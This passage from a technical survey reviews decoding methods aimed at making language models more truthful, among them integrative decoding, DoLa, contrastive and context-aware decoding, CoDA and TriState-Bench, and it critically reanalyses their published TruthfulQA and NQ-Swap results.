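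Ai and colleagues only partly tested the original idea, because they didn't ask the models what others would answer. They instead estimated expected votes from how often each pair of models agreed across the whole set of questions. This estimate can't reflect knowledge that a particular question has a popular wrong answer, and the original method needs that knowledge to get the Philadelphia question right. A closer test would be to ask each model to predict the other models' answers to the same question.

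### Integrative decoding

The best results for agreement on TruthfulQA come from Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*. Their method combines sampled answers while writing a new one:

1. Sample several answers to the question, at temperature 0.7.
2. Build one prompt for each sample, containing the question, the sampled answer, and a request to answer the question again.
3. Run all the prompts in parallel. For each possible next token, add up its log-probabilities under all of them.
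4. Add the token with the highest total to the new answer in every prompt, and repeat until the answer is complete.

A token wins only if it is reasonably likely under most of the prompts, since one very low probability can sink its total. Cheng and colleagues chose the number of samples, up to 16, on separate validation questions. GPT-4 judged the answers with the reference answers in view. The scores below are the percentage truthful multiplied by the percentage informative:

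| Model | Greedy | Integrative decoding | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 | 62.8 | 11.2 |
| Mistral | 74.7 | 78.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 |
| GLM-4 | 57.2 | 64.5 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of 11.2 percentage points is the largest of these six gains, which average about seven points. For every model, at least 99% of the new answers were informative, so refusals don't explain the gains.

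This seems to conflict with the theory that agreement strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. One possible explanation is that the correct answer is split among several wordings. In the earlier missing-person example, greedy decoding gives the myth, at 0.40, because the correct advice is split among three openings at 0.20 each. Combining samples might count those three wordings as one answer, with a total of 0.60.

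A simple model shows when it would. Suppose that, after reading a sampled answer, the model repeats its meaning with probability c, and divides any probability on the fact equally among the three wordings. Adding up the log-probabilities, an opening for the fact beats the myth only if:

(correct samples − myth samples) / all samples > ln 3 / ln(c / (1 − c))

With 16 samples, this gives:

| Chance of repeating the sample's meaning | Correct samples needed out of 16 |
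|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 99% | 10 |
| Almost 100% | 9 |

If the model nearly always repeats the meaning, the method is equivalent to a vote by meaning. Otherwise the fact needs more than a bare majority, because the split between wordings still counts against it. In the missing-person example, 53% of samples at temperature 0.7 would be correct. The method would give the fact about 30% of the time if c is 99%, and 2% of the time if c is 90%. Split wordings can therefore produce a gain, but mainly on questions where well over half the samples give the fact and greedy decoding misses it.

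Another result suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues also tested a method that breaks each sampled answer into separate claims, checks them against the other samples, and returns the answer with the most support. This method should also combine support from answers that are worded differently, but it gained only two points on average. Integrative decoding may gain its extra five points because the model reads an answer and then reconsiders the question. Running integrative decoding on TruthfulQA with a single sample would help separate the two effects, because the model would still reconsider the question but couldn't use agreement between samples.

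Agreement among samples also helps with errors unrelated to popular beliefs. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) used Llama 2 to summarize news articles one sentence at a time. For each sentence, they drew five samples and kept the one that shared the most words with the others. On one set of articles, human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On another set, the two methods were almost equal. The facts were in the article, so the method only had to remove details that appeared in few samples.

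### Facts a model encodes but rarely gives

A model may contain information about the right answer even when that answer seldom appears in its samples. Orgad and colleagues looked for this information with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes as it processes an answer. They trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, then used it to choose among the 30 samples for each question.

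On the TriviaQA questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the probe picked the right answer 27% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. A random sample was right 15% to 22% of the time, and choosing the most common answer was never right. On the question about the Welsh town, the probe chose "Blaenavon", which appeared once, over "Caerleon", which appeared 29 times.

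A random sample may be too easy a baseline. When there are only two distinct answers, choosing between them by coin toss would be right half the time, however rarely the model gave the correct one. But a coin toss would do badly on questions the model mostly answered correctly, and the probe scored 89% to 95% on those, so the probe must be using some real information. Its overall benefit over a vote was modest. It gained four points and two points in the two instruction-tuned models, made no difference in one base model, and lost three points in the other.

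The probe can choose only among answers the model has produced, so it scored zero when none of the 30 samples was right. Tan and colleagues' probes could still detect many self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same kind of question. But detecting that "24 hours" is wrong doesn't supply the correct advice. Orgad and colleagues mention a later study by Gekhman and colleagues (2025) devoted entirely to such hidden knowledge.

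Changing the sampling settings is an inefficient way to reach these facts. If a fact has a probability of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the only alternative is a single wrong answer, raising the temperature to 2 reduces this to about 100 samples, but in a real vocabulary it also makes many irrelevant tokens more likely. Even then, the fact would be one answer among a hundred, so it would lose a vote among the samples.

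## Experiments that contrast two models or two layers

Asking the same model again rarely changes a wrong answer that it gives consistently. Contrastive methods might change it, because they use a second set of scores. The main early test on misconceptions is in the DoLa paper, where Chuang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with DoLa on TruthfulQA, using four sizes of LLaMA base model. For the three larger models, they also tried contrastive decoding, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the amateur. They used a GPT-3 model trained for the purpose to judge the written answers.

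### More truthful answers or more refusals

The differences were largest for the 33-billion-parameter model (all figures are percentages of answers):

| Method | Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" | Both truthful and informative, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.5 | 69.0 | 38.1 | 31.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 36.7 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 8.2 | 49.1 |

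Contrastive decoding had by far the best truthfulness score and cut the share of false answers from 37.5% to 18.5%. But refusals rose by about 25 percentage points, and informative answers fell by 24.

The last column still shows contrastive decoding producing more answers that were both true and informative than greedy decoding, probably because of how the score was calculated. The 36.7% is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share (0.815 × 0.450). This would be the correct share of answers that are both if truth and informativeness were unrelated, but a refusal counts as truthful and usually as uninformative, so the real share is smaller.

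The greedy and DoLa scores don't follow this formula. For all four model sizes, they are within one point of the smallest possible overlap, which is the sum of the two shares minus 100%. For contrastive decoding on the 33-billion model, that minimum is 26.5%. If the real overlap is also near the minimum, contrastive decoding lowered this model's joint score from about 32% to about 27%. Under the same assumption, the 13-billion model's gain shrinks from 12 points to about 3, and the 65-billion model's gain of almost 9 points becomes a loss of about 2.

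Chuang and colleagues suspect that contrastive decoding made the models follow the prompt more closely, including its sample refusal. The refusal rates under greedy decoding fit this account, because every expert already refused more often than the amateur. The 7-billion-parameter amateur refused 2.9% of the time, while the 13-, 33- and 65-billion-parameter experts refused 6.7%, 38.1% and 19.1% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised the experts' rates to 20.3%, 62.7% and 44.6%. Running the experts again without the sample refusal in the prompt would test this more directly.

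### What DoLa replaced

DoLa reduced refusals at every model size and raised the joint score by 12 to 17 points. Each answer is either false, truthful but uninformative, or both truthful and informative, so the changes in these three shares must add up to zero. Working them out from the paper's figures shows that the gain had different sources in different models:

| LLaMA model | Change in false answers | Change in truthful but uninformative answers | Change in answers that are both |
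|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −11.7 | −2.2 | +13.9 |
| 13 billion | −10.0 | −2.2 | +12.2 |
| 33 billion | +6.1 | −23.5 | +17.4 |
| 65 billion | −4.1 | −10.3 | +14.4 |

In the two smaller models, most of the gain corresponds to a drop in false answers, which is what a remedy for misconceptions should produce. In the 33-billion model, false answers became more common, and the joint score rose only because the model refused less and was right more often than wrong when it answered. The 65-billion model falls between these two cases. These are net changes, so they don't show how many individual answers changed from a myth to a fact.

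The fall in refusals may not be entirely due to the contrast between layers. Chuang and colleagues also combined DoLa with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty applied to the prompt, it would have made the words of the sample refusal in the prompt less likely. They tested the penalty separately only on reasoning tasks, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding.

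DoLa also raised the joint score of MPT-7B, a base model from another company, from 26.6% to 46.0%. But it made a GPT-2 model with about 335 million parameters do worse than guessing on FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true continuation of a news passage from four options. That model's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

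### Answers that changed

In the paper's examples, all from the 33-billion-parameter model, DoLa corrected some wrong answers. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model answered July 4, 1776 with greedy decoding and August 2 with DoLa. With greedy decoding, it also said that people must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, but with DoLa it said they can report a disappearance to the police immediately. Asked how to contact the dead, it recommended séances and Ouija boards with greedy decoding, while with DoLa it answered that there is no known scientific way.

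In one example, DoLa scored worse than greedy decoding. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the model replied under greedy decoding that it had no comment, which counts as truthful. Under DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily. The judge marked this as false, though it is hardly a popular myth and arguably isn't wrong.

These examples show that contrasting layers can change which fact a model gives. Chuang and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

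### Why MC2 rose while MC1 fell

When the 33-billion-parameter model used DoLa on multiple-choice questions, MC2 (the share of probability on true options) rose from 49.5% to 62.3%, but MC1 (how often the best true option ranks first) fell from 31.7% to 30.5%. Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall to MC1 being more sensitive to small fluctuations. The fall is only about ten questions, so chance could explain it. The rise in MC2 is much too large to be chance, but it comes partly from an unusual way of scoring.

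An ordinary log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers an answer's total or leaves it unchanged. DoLa's raw score for a token is the logarithm of a ratio, which can be positive. The full method turns these scores back into probabilities with a softmax, but Chuang and colleagues left out that step for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, and only for that test, because the results were better without it. They report both versions for LLaMA-7B:

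| Scoring | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9% | 52.2% |
| DoLa without softmax | 32.2% | 63.8% |

Half of the gain in MC2 disappears when the scores are probabilities again.

Without the softmax, longer answers have an advantage. Suppose a false option has 8 tokens and a true one has 12, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −8 and −12, so the true option gets 2% of the probability. Adding 2 to every token's score adds no information about the question, but it changes the totals to 8 and 12 and gives the true option 98%.

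DoLa can add a constant in this way. If the early layer's distribution is uniform, subtracting its log-probabilities adds the logarithm of the vocabulary size to every token's score, which is about 10.4 points for LLaMA's 32,000 tokens. A softmax would cancel this constant. Without one, an extra token in one answer can outweigh a large difference in plausibility between two answers.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this explanation directly. They shifted a model's ordinary logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and scored the options without a softmax. This involves no contrast between layers at all:

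| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, constant added | MC2, ordinary | MC2, constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.7% | 31.8% | 40.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.0% | 33.4% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8% | 35.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2% | 40.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% |

On LLaMA 7B, adding a constant gave almost the same MC2 as DoLa without the softmax, which scored 61.8% in the paper's runs. On the three large models, adding a constant raised MC2 and lowered MC1, as DoLa had done on LLaMA 33B. The paper didn't test LLaMA 33B, but a bonus for length is also a good explanation for that model's higher MC2 and lower MC1.

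An experiment in the DoLa paper's appendix, which used only layer 0 as the early layer, supports the same conclusion. At layer 0, the model hasn't yet combined the latest token with the rest of the question, so this layer can't contain a misconception about the answer. Contrasting with it still gave MC2 scores of 61% to 64%, within three points of full DoLa at every model size.

On LLaMA 7B, DoLa kept a gain of about six points in MC1 even with the softmax. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced that gain only when they switched off the plausibility constraint. With the usual threshold of 0.1, MC1 was 25.5%, slightly below the score with ordinary decoding. Chuang and colleagues report a threshold of 0.1, but their softmax scores closely match those Da Silva and colleagues got with the constraint off.

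None of this affects the written answers, because greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token at each step, and that token is the same with or without a softmax. The written results are therefore better evidence for DoLa than the multiple-choice results, despite the complications with refusals.

### Later methods that contrast layers

Newer variants mostly change how the method chooses the early layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it by how the model spreads its attention (the weight each earlier token has in the computation) at each layer. Its best version for LLaMA-7B has an MC2 of 62.8%, which the paper describes as well above DoLa. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists 52.2% for DoLa with the softmax, but DoLa scores 63.8% without it, so whether a new method beats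 DoLa can depend on which DoLa score is used. On the 33- and 65-billion-parameter LLaMA models, the attention-based methods led on MC2 and DoLa led on MC1.

Another method, ICD, creates an amateur by fine-tuning a copy of the model to produce falsehoods, then subtracts the amateur's scores from the expert's. The 2024 comparison lists ICD at 46.3% on MC1 and 69.1% on MC2, well above the other contrastive methods. However, ICD's expert was the chat version of Llama 2, so its lead over the Llama 2 base model, which scored 24.6% on MC1, would include any gain from chat training.

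DoLa's low refusal rates on the original LLaMA models have not carried over everywhere. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) has four sets of DoLa results on TruthfulQA, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|
| 71.75% | 61.46% | 16.75% |
| 72.25% | 67.40% | 20.75% |
| 79.25% | 43.25% | 43.50% |
| 82.75% | 33.25% | 54.50% |

These results rank in the same order by truthfulness as by refusals. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a question that its method answers truthfully and informatively, while the methods it was compared with reply "I have no comment". This is encouraging, but it is a single chosen example.

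DoLa's assumption that facts emerge in later layers than misconceptions also looks doubtful on the questions it was meant for. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the layers and found that both stayed low until they rose sharply at the same layer, so earlier layers contain little information about which answer is right. This fits their finding that DoLa brought little or no gain on most models outside the first LLaMA family. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found limited benefit from token-level methods.

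DoLa slightly reduces confident errors but also loses some correct answers. Huang and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning multiplies such errors, tested it on 4,422 factual questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reduced confident wrong answers from 324 to 297, the best result of the five remedies they tested, and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If about half of the answers were originally correct, DoLa lost about 60 of them, roughly twice the number of confident errors it removed. These were recall questions, so a method might do better on popular myths.

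### Gains in reasoning, losses in recall

Contrasting two models can work well on other tasks. O'Brien and Lewis tested it on reasoning problems, contrasting LLaMA models that wrote out their working with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method raised the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.0% to 56.8%. With a majority vote over 20 samples, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 74.0%.

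The plausibility constraint might have produced the voting gain by itself, since it removes unlikely tokens before sampling. O'Brien and Lewis tested this by keeping the constraint and setting the contrast strength to zero. This improved single samples, as expected, since it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. But as the number of samples grew, the constraint alone stopped helping, while the full method still helped. The contrast was therefore the main source of the gain from voting.

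Contrastive decoding made recall slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, where the model answered without written reasoning, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a science test. The TriviaQA loss is less certain because the test's answer lists omit some correct answers. O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that 49 from ordinary decoding and 46 from contrastive decoding were correct. Extrapolating from these samples gives corrected scores of 85.8% for ordinary decoding and 83.7% for contrastive decoding, but with only 100 answers in each sample, the difference has a standard error of about two points.

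A loss in recall fits the theory, since the contrast can promote a rare wrong answer over a fact that both models know. Written reasoning gives the expert more chances to outperform the amateur. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the written reasoning from the examples in the GSM8K prompt, contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement. A short question about a myth is more like that test than like a maths problem with written reasoning.

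Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of amateur. With the fully trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the amateur, GSM8K accuracy was 49.9%, slightly below greedy decoding. Using the same model from a tenth of the way through its training gave 57.0%. Chuang and colleagues used the fully trained model as the amateur on TruthfulQA. They tried smaller amateurs only on GSM8K, where most did no better than greedy decoding, so a well-chosen amateur might give better results on TruthfulQA than they reported.

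### When a popular fact hides a rarer one

Researchers can test how popularity itself causes errors by controlling how often each fact appears in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, did this for pairs of facts with similar wording. They call it "knowledge overshadowing" when a common association makes a model ignore part of a question. For instance, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open-weight model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, in its answer.

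They fine-tuned five models on artificial facts, such as invented dates and places for events, making one answer 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They then divided how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question by how often it gave that answer to the question where it was correct. The ratio accounts for models that hadn't learned the common fact properly.

| Common to rare examples | Llama-2-7B, dates | Llama-2-7B, places | Pythia-410M, places |
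|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 45.7% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| 25 to 1 | 50.4% | 59.4% | 33.6% |
| 50 to 1 | 58.8% | 67.8% | 42.6% |
| 100 to 1 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 60.0% |

All the training statements were true within the artificial data, so imbalance alone was enough to produce false answers.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random token sequences, with ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. They found that the error rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

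R = a × log(P / P₀)

Here R is the relative error rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and a and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to R. In the places column for Llama-2-7B, a straight line from the first value to the last predicts 60.4% at 25 to 1 and 67.4% at 50 to 1, close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%. The dates column fits less well. The law can only hold over a limited range of ratios, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

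The same form held for two other quantities. One is the length of the whole question relative to the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from one about politicians, so the ratio is 7 tokens to 1, and a model may answer "Kim Jong Un". The other is model size, and larger models make more of these errors. The law, fitted on the random sequences, predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on natural language with an average relative error of 8%.

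The effect of size may depend on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured the error rate throughout training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It often rose to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to zero, and larger models recovered faster. They attribute this to common examples accounting for most of the loss at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, rare examples make up more of the remaining loss, and training shifts to them.

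A misconception may not fade in the same way. In these experiments, the common and rare questions differ by at least one token, so a model can learn to answer both correctly. With a misconception, the training text contains different answers to the same question, so further training may strengthen the wrong one.

### Contrasting a question with a shortened copy

Overshadowing also suggests an amateur for contrastive decoding, namely the same model given a question with the neglected word removed. The 2025 version of the method, called CoDA, works in three steps:

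1. Mask parts of the question in turn, and compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without each part.
2. If masking a word leaves the probabilities much as they were, treat that word as overshadowed.
3. Subtract the log-probabilities for the masked question from those for the full one, keeping only reasonably likely tokens.

In an invented example, a user asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.50 and a correct name 0.20. Without "African" in the question, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.02. Dividing each name's probability with "African" by its probability without it gives about 0.8 for Bengio and 10 for the correct name, so the contrast selects the correct name.

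In the 2024 experiments, an earlier version of the method cut error rates by 11% to 39% in relative terms. For Llama-2-7B on dates, the rate fell from 45.7% to 32.3% at a ratio of 10 to 1, and from 70.5% to 52.4% at 100 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with other methods in 2025. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B-chat. The proverb test asks for an unusual ending to a familiar saying, and the other two use overshadowed facts:

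| Method | Proverbs | Dates | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 28.8 | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| Self-consistency | 27.6 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| DoLa | 32.5 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| CoDA | 41.9 | 65.0 | 46.8 |

In one version of self-consistency, the model picks the most consistent of several answers. Across two models and seven tasks, this method scored below greedy decoding in 9 of 14 cases, as one would expect when the popular answer is wrong. DoLa scored above greedy decoding in 12 of the 14, so it can help with errors of this kind, though its record on misconceptions is mixed.

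CoDA needs a word in the question that the model is neglecting, and some questions with a common wrong answer contain one. Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, so a model that gives this as the signing date may be neglecting the word "signed". Contrasting the question with a copy that lacks this word could favour August 2, although neither paper tested such a case. The question about missing persons has no such word. The 24-hour wait is a popular answer to the whole question, so masking part of the question would not clearly favour the correct advice.

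## Experiments in which a supplied text conflicts with what the model learned

An answer is faithful if it agrees with a text in the prompt, and true if it agrees with the facts. If a document says that Lyon is the capital of France, "Lyon" is the faithful answer and "Paris" is the true one. Most experiments on context-aware decoding (CAD), which amplifies the effect of a supplied text, measure faithfulness, so a higher score means more false answers when the text is false.

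### What the original tests rewarded

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested CAD on two datasets designed to create a conflict. NQ-Swap takes real Google searches with documents that answer them, and replaces the true answer in each document with a random entity. The model scores a point for giving the replacement. MemoTrap asks for an unusual ending to a proverb, such as "Better late than early", and the model fails if it writes "never". The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the target, including on the original documents:

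| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | Original documents | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | NQ-Swap | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | MemoTrap | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Original documents | 85.5 | 82.5 |

A model scores on NQ-Swap by repeating a false answer planted in the supplied document, so the score doesn't measure truthfulness. LLaMA-30B repeated almost four times as many planted answers with CAD as without it. A low score doesn't show that a model is truthful, because it may have given some third answer or used a wording that the exact-match test rejects. CAD also raised LLaMA-30B's score by ten points on the original documents, where the answer given in the text is true, so it made this model copy more whether the document was true or false.

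Shi and colleagues present CAD as a way to override what a model has learned with reliable and trusted information. A planted falsehood is a reasonable test of this, since a model that answers with it must have used the document. But the test assumes that someone has already checked the document.

MemoTrap's tasks resemble questions with a common wrong answer in that a popular phrase competes with the right response. However, the prompt specifies which ending to use, and neither ending is a fact. The result shows that CAD can stop a model from completing a memorised phrase when the prompt supplies a different ending.

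### Methods that decide when to amplify the text

CAD amplifies the supplied text's influence by the same strength on every question, which can lower accuracy when the text and the model already agree. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that CAD's accuracy was on average 8.1% below that of greedy decoding in tests with little conflict. Several later methods therefore try to detect a conflict before amplifying the text's influence.

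*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes COIECD. The method measures how surprising each token is when the model is given the text (its negative log-probability) and compares this to the model's entropy without the text. It treats tokens outside a normal range as signs of conflict.

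In the published formula, however, the entropy without the text is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. At the default settings, the method therefore tests only the distribution with the text. If at least two tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, COIECD gives those tokens their CAD scores. If only the top token does, it keeps its ordinary score. Apart from its treatment of some extremely unlikely tokens, the method amplifies the text's influence whenever no token is clearly the most likely given the text.

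Yuan and colleagues separated questions on which Llama 2 13B's own knowledge conflicted with the document from those on which it agreed. These were original documents, so exact matches here do measure correct answers:

| Questions | Ordinary decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 38.5% | 40.5% | 39.9% |
| No conflict | 73.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |

COIECD kept most of CAD's gain and avoided most of its loss, but the gain was small. It disappeared when Yuan and colleagues supplied the top passage from a search system instead of a document known to contain the answer. In that test, ordinary decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8% on the conflict questions, and CAD scored 16.2%.

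*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets CAD's strength separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, a true text was too weak to change the greedy answer. The divergence there is 0.05 (with the remaining probability on a third answer), but CAD needs a strength of 0.09 to change the answer. AdaCAD therefore still gives the misconception, or the fact if the labels are swapped so that the text is false.

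To test what happens without a conflict, Wang and colleagues created NQ-Synth. They asked Llama 3 70B 500 questions and rewrote each document to contain the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The table also includes CoCoA, a method from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*:

| Method | NQ-Swap: gives the planted answer | NQ-Synth: gives its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
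| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

AdaCAD avoids nearly all of CAD's loss on NQ-Synth, while copying fewer planted answers. Neither column measures whether answers are true, because a model that repeats its own mistake on NQ-Synth is still marked correct.

CoCoA seems to combine the best of both, but its published formula makes that hard to explain. The method gives the text a weight λ between 0 and 1:

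λ = σ(5 ln m − D − ΔH)

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and m is the top token's lead over the second when the model has the text. D is a divergence that is sensitive to unlikely tokens, and ΔH is how much the text reduces entropy. A larger D makes λ smaller, so more conflict gives the text less weight, although the paper describes the opposite. The weight is also at most 1, so this method, unlike CAD, can't give the text more influence than ordinary decoding does.

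Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA's public code differs from the paper. By default, the code fixes λ at 0.5 and adds another term, which makes it equivalent to CAD with a strength of 0.5. In their tests on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, CoCoA scored 22.2% and greedy decoding scored 31.6%. Khandelwal and colleagues had reported 49.3% for CoCoA and 44.6% for greedy decoding, so CoCoA's advantage is doubtful until someone reproduces it. They also warn that stronger reliance on outside text could amplify misleading content.

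### TriState-Bench

All of these methods assume that the text deserves at least as much weight as ordinary decoding gives it. To test that assumption, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench, which checks what each model knows before choosing its questions:

1. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact has three differently worded questions, a true text and a false text. In one false text, John Adams is the first president of the United States.
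2. The model answers all three questions without a text, once with greedy decoding and several times with sampling. A question counts as known if the greedy answer is right and enough of the samples are too. It counts as missed if the greedy answer is wrong and few samples are right.
3. A fact enters the test only if the model knows all three questions or misses all three. The rest count as uncertain.

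They then tested 400 cases in each of three states: correction (the model is wrong and the text is true), resistance (the model is right and the text is false) and agreement (both are right). The table shows exact-match percentages averaged over four base models. The equal mix gives the same weight to the model's distributions with and without the text. ARR is their own method.

| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
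|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no text | 0.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Greedy, with text | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| CAD | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| CoCoA | 48.4 | 0.8 | 44.6 |
| Equal mix | 32.8 | 28.2 | 87.1 |
| ARR | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

A false text almost eliminated correct answers even under greedy decoding, so the methods that amplify the text could reduce accuracy only slightly further in the resistance state. Their losses in the other two states are more surprising because the text in those states is true. Many of these errors are in the form of the answer, as theory predicts. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" with a moderate weight on the text, but copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids with strong amplification. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B sometimes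 produced strings of underscores.

Adaptive regime routing (ARR), described earlier, amplifies a text's effect only if the text raises the model's top token probability. Otherwise, ARR moves back towards the distribution without the text. As in AdaCAD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence sets the size of the adjustment.

ARR raised exact matches in the resistance state from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, depending on the model. The equal mix did slightly better there but lost most of the corrections, while ARR kept nearly all of them. ARR's confidence comparison therefore provides useful information about which source is right on these questions. However, ARR still failed most resistance questions, while the same models answered 83% of them correctly with no text.

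ARR's average in the correction state also combines a rise from 59.5% to 75.0% on Llama 3 8B with falls of two to four points on the other three models. Part of the rise may again come from the form of the answers. On the agreement questions, greedy decoding with Llama 3 8B scored 91% without a text and only 65% with a true one, probably because the model often continued past the answer.

ARR did less well in other tests. On Natural Questions, where the documents are true, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4%. With the chat version of Llama 2 13B, ARR raised resistance by 10.5 points but lowered correction by 17.8, leaving the overall score six points below that of greedy decoding.

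### What a confidence gap can and cannot reveal

The confidence gap shows which of two distributions has the higher peak. This helps when the distribution peaks lower for a model's wrong answers than for its right ones, as it may when the model is guessing about an obscure fact. It fails when the model assigns high probability to a misconception.

Suppose the model gives the fact 0.95 and the misconception 0.04, and a false text changes these to 0.35 and 0.60. The top probability falls, so ARR moves back towards the original distribution. With the remaining probability on a third answer, the divergence is 0.33, which gives the text a weight of 0.67. The fact then ends up about twice as likely as the misconception. The second row exchanges the two answers and makes the text true:

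| Case | Without text: fact, misconception | With text: fact, misconception | Ordinary answer with text | ARR's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact held confidently, false text | 0.95, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.60 | Misconception | Fact |
| Misconception held confidently, true text | 0.04, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.35 | Fact | Misconception |

In the second row, the correction had worked, and ARR undid it.

TriState-Bench doesn't show how often the second case occurs. Its correction questions are ones that the model missed in all three wordings, and the calibration counts both scattered guesses and a repeated popular falsehood as wrong. Reporting ARR's results separately for repeated and scattered wrong answers would be a much closer test of misconceptions.

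*Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) had already compared confidence, using the same two top probabilities to set how strongly a relevant passage should count. Its method also subtracts the scores the model gives when it is shown an irrelevant passage. On TriviaQA, the method raised Llama 2 70B's score with the text from 76.1% to 81.7%, compared with 79.7% without any text. The paper notes that retrieved text may be inaccurate, but this test used passages that supported the right answer.

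### Scoring the same text for faithfulness and truth

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, give a model the same question and text under two instructions. One says to follow the text strictly, and the other says to prefer the true answer if the text is misleading. On NQ-Swap, the planted answer counts as correct under the first instruction and the real answer under the second. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were:

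| Instruction | Answer counted as correct | Ordinary decoding | Intent-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | Planted | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Prefer the truth | Real | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| No text supplied | Real | 91.5% | Not applicable |

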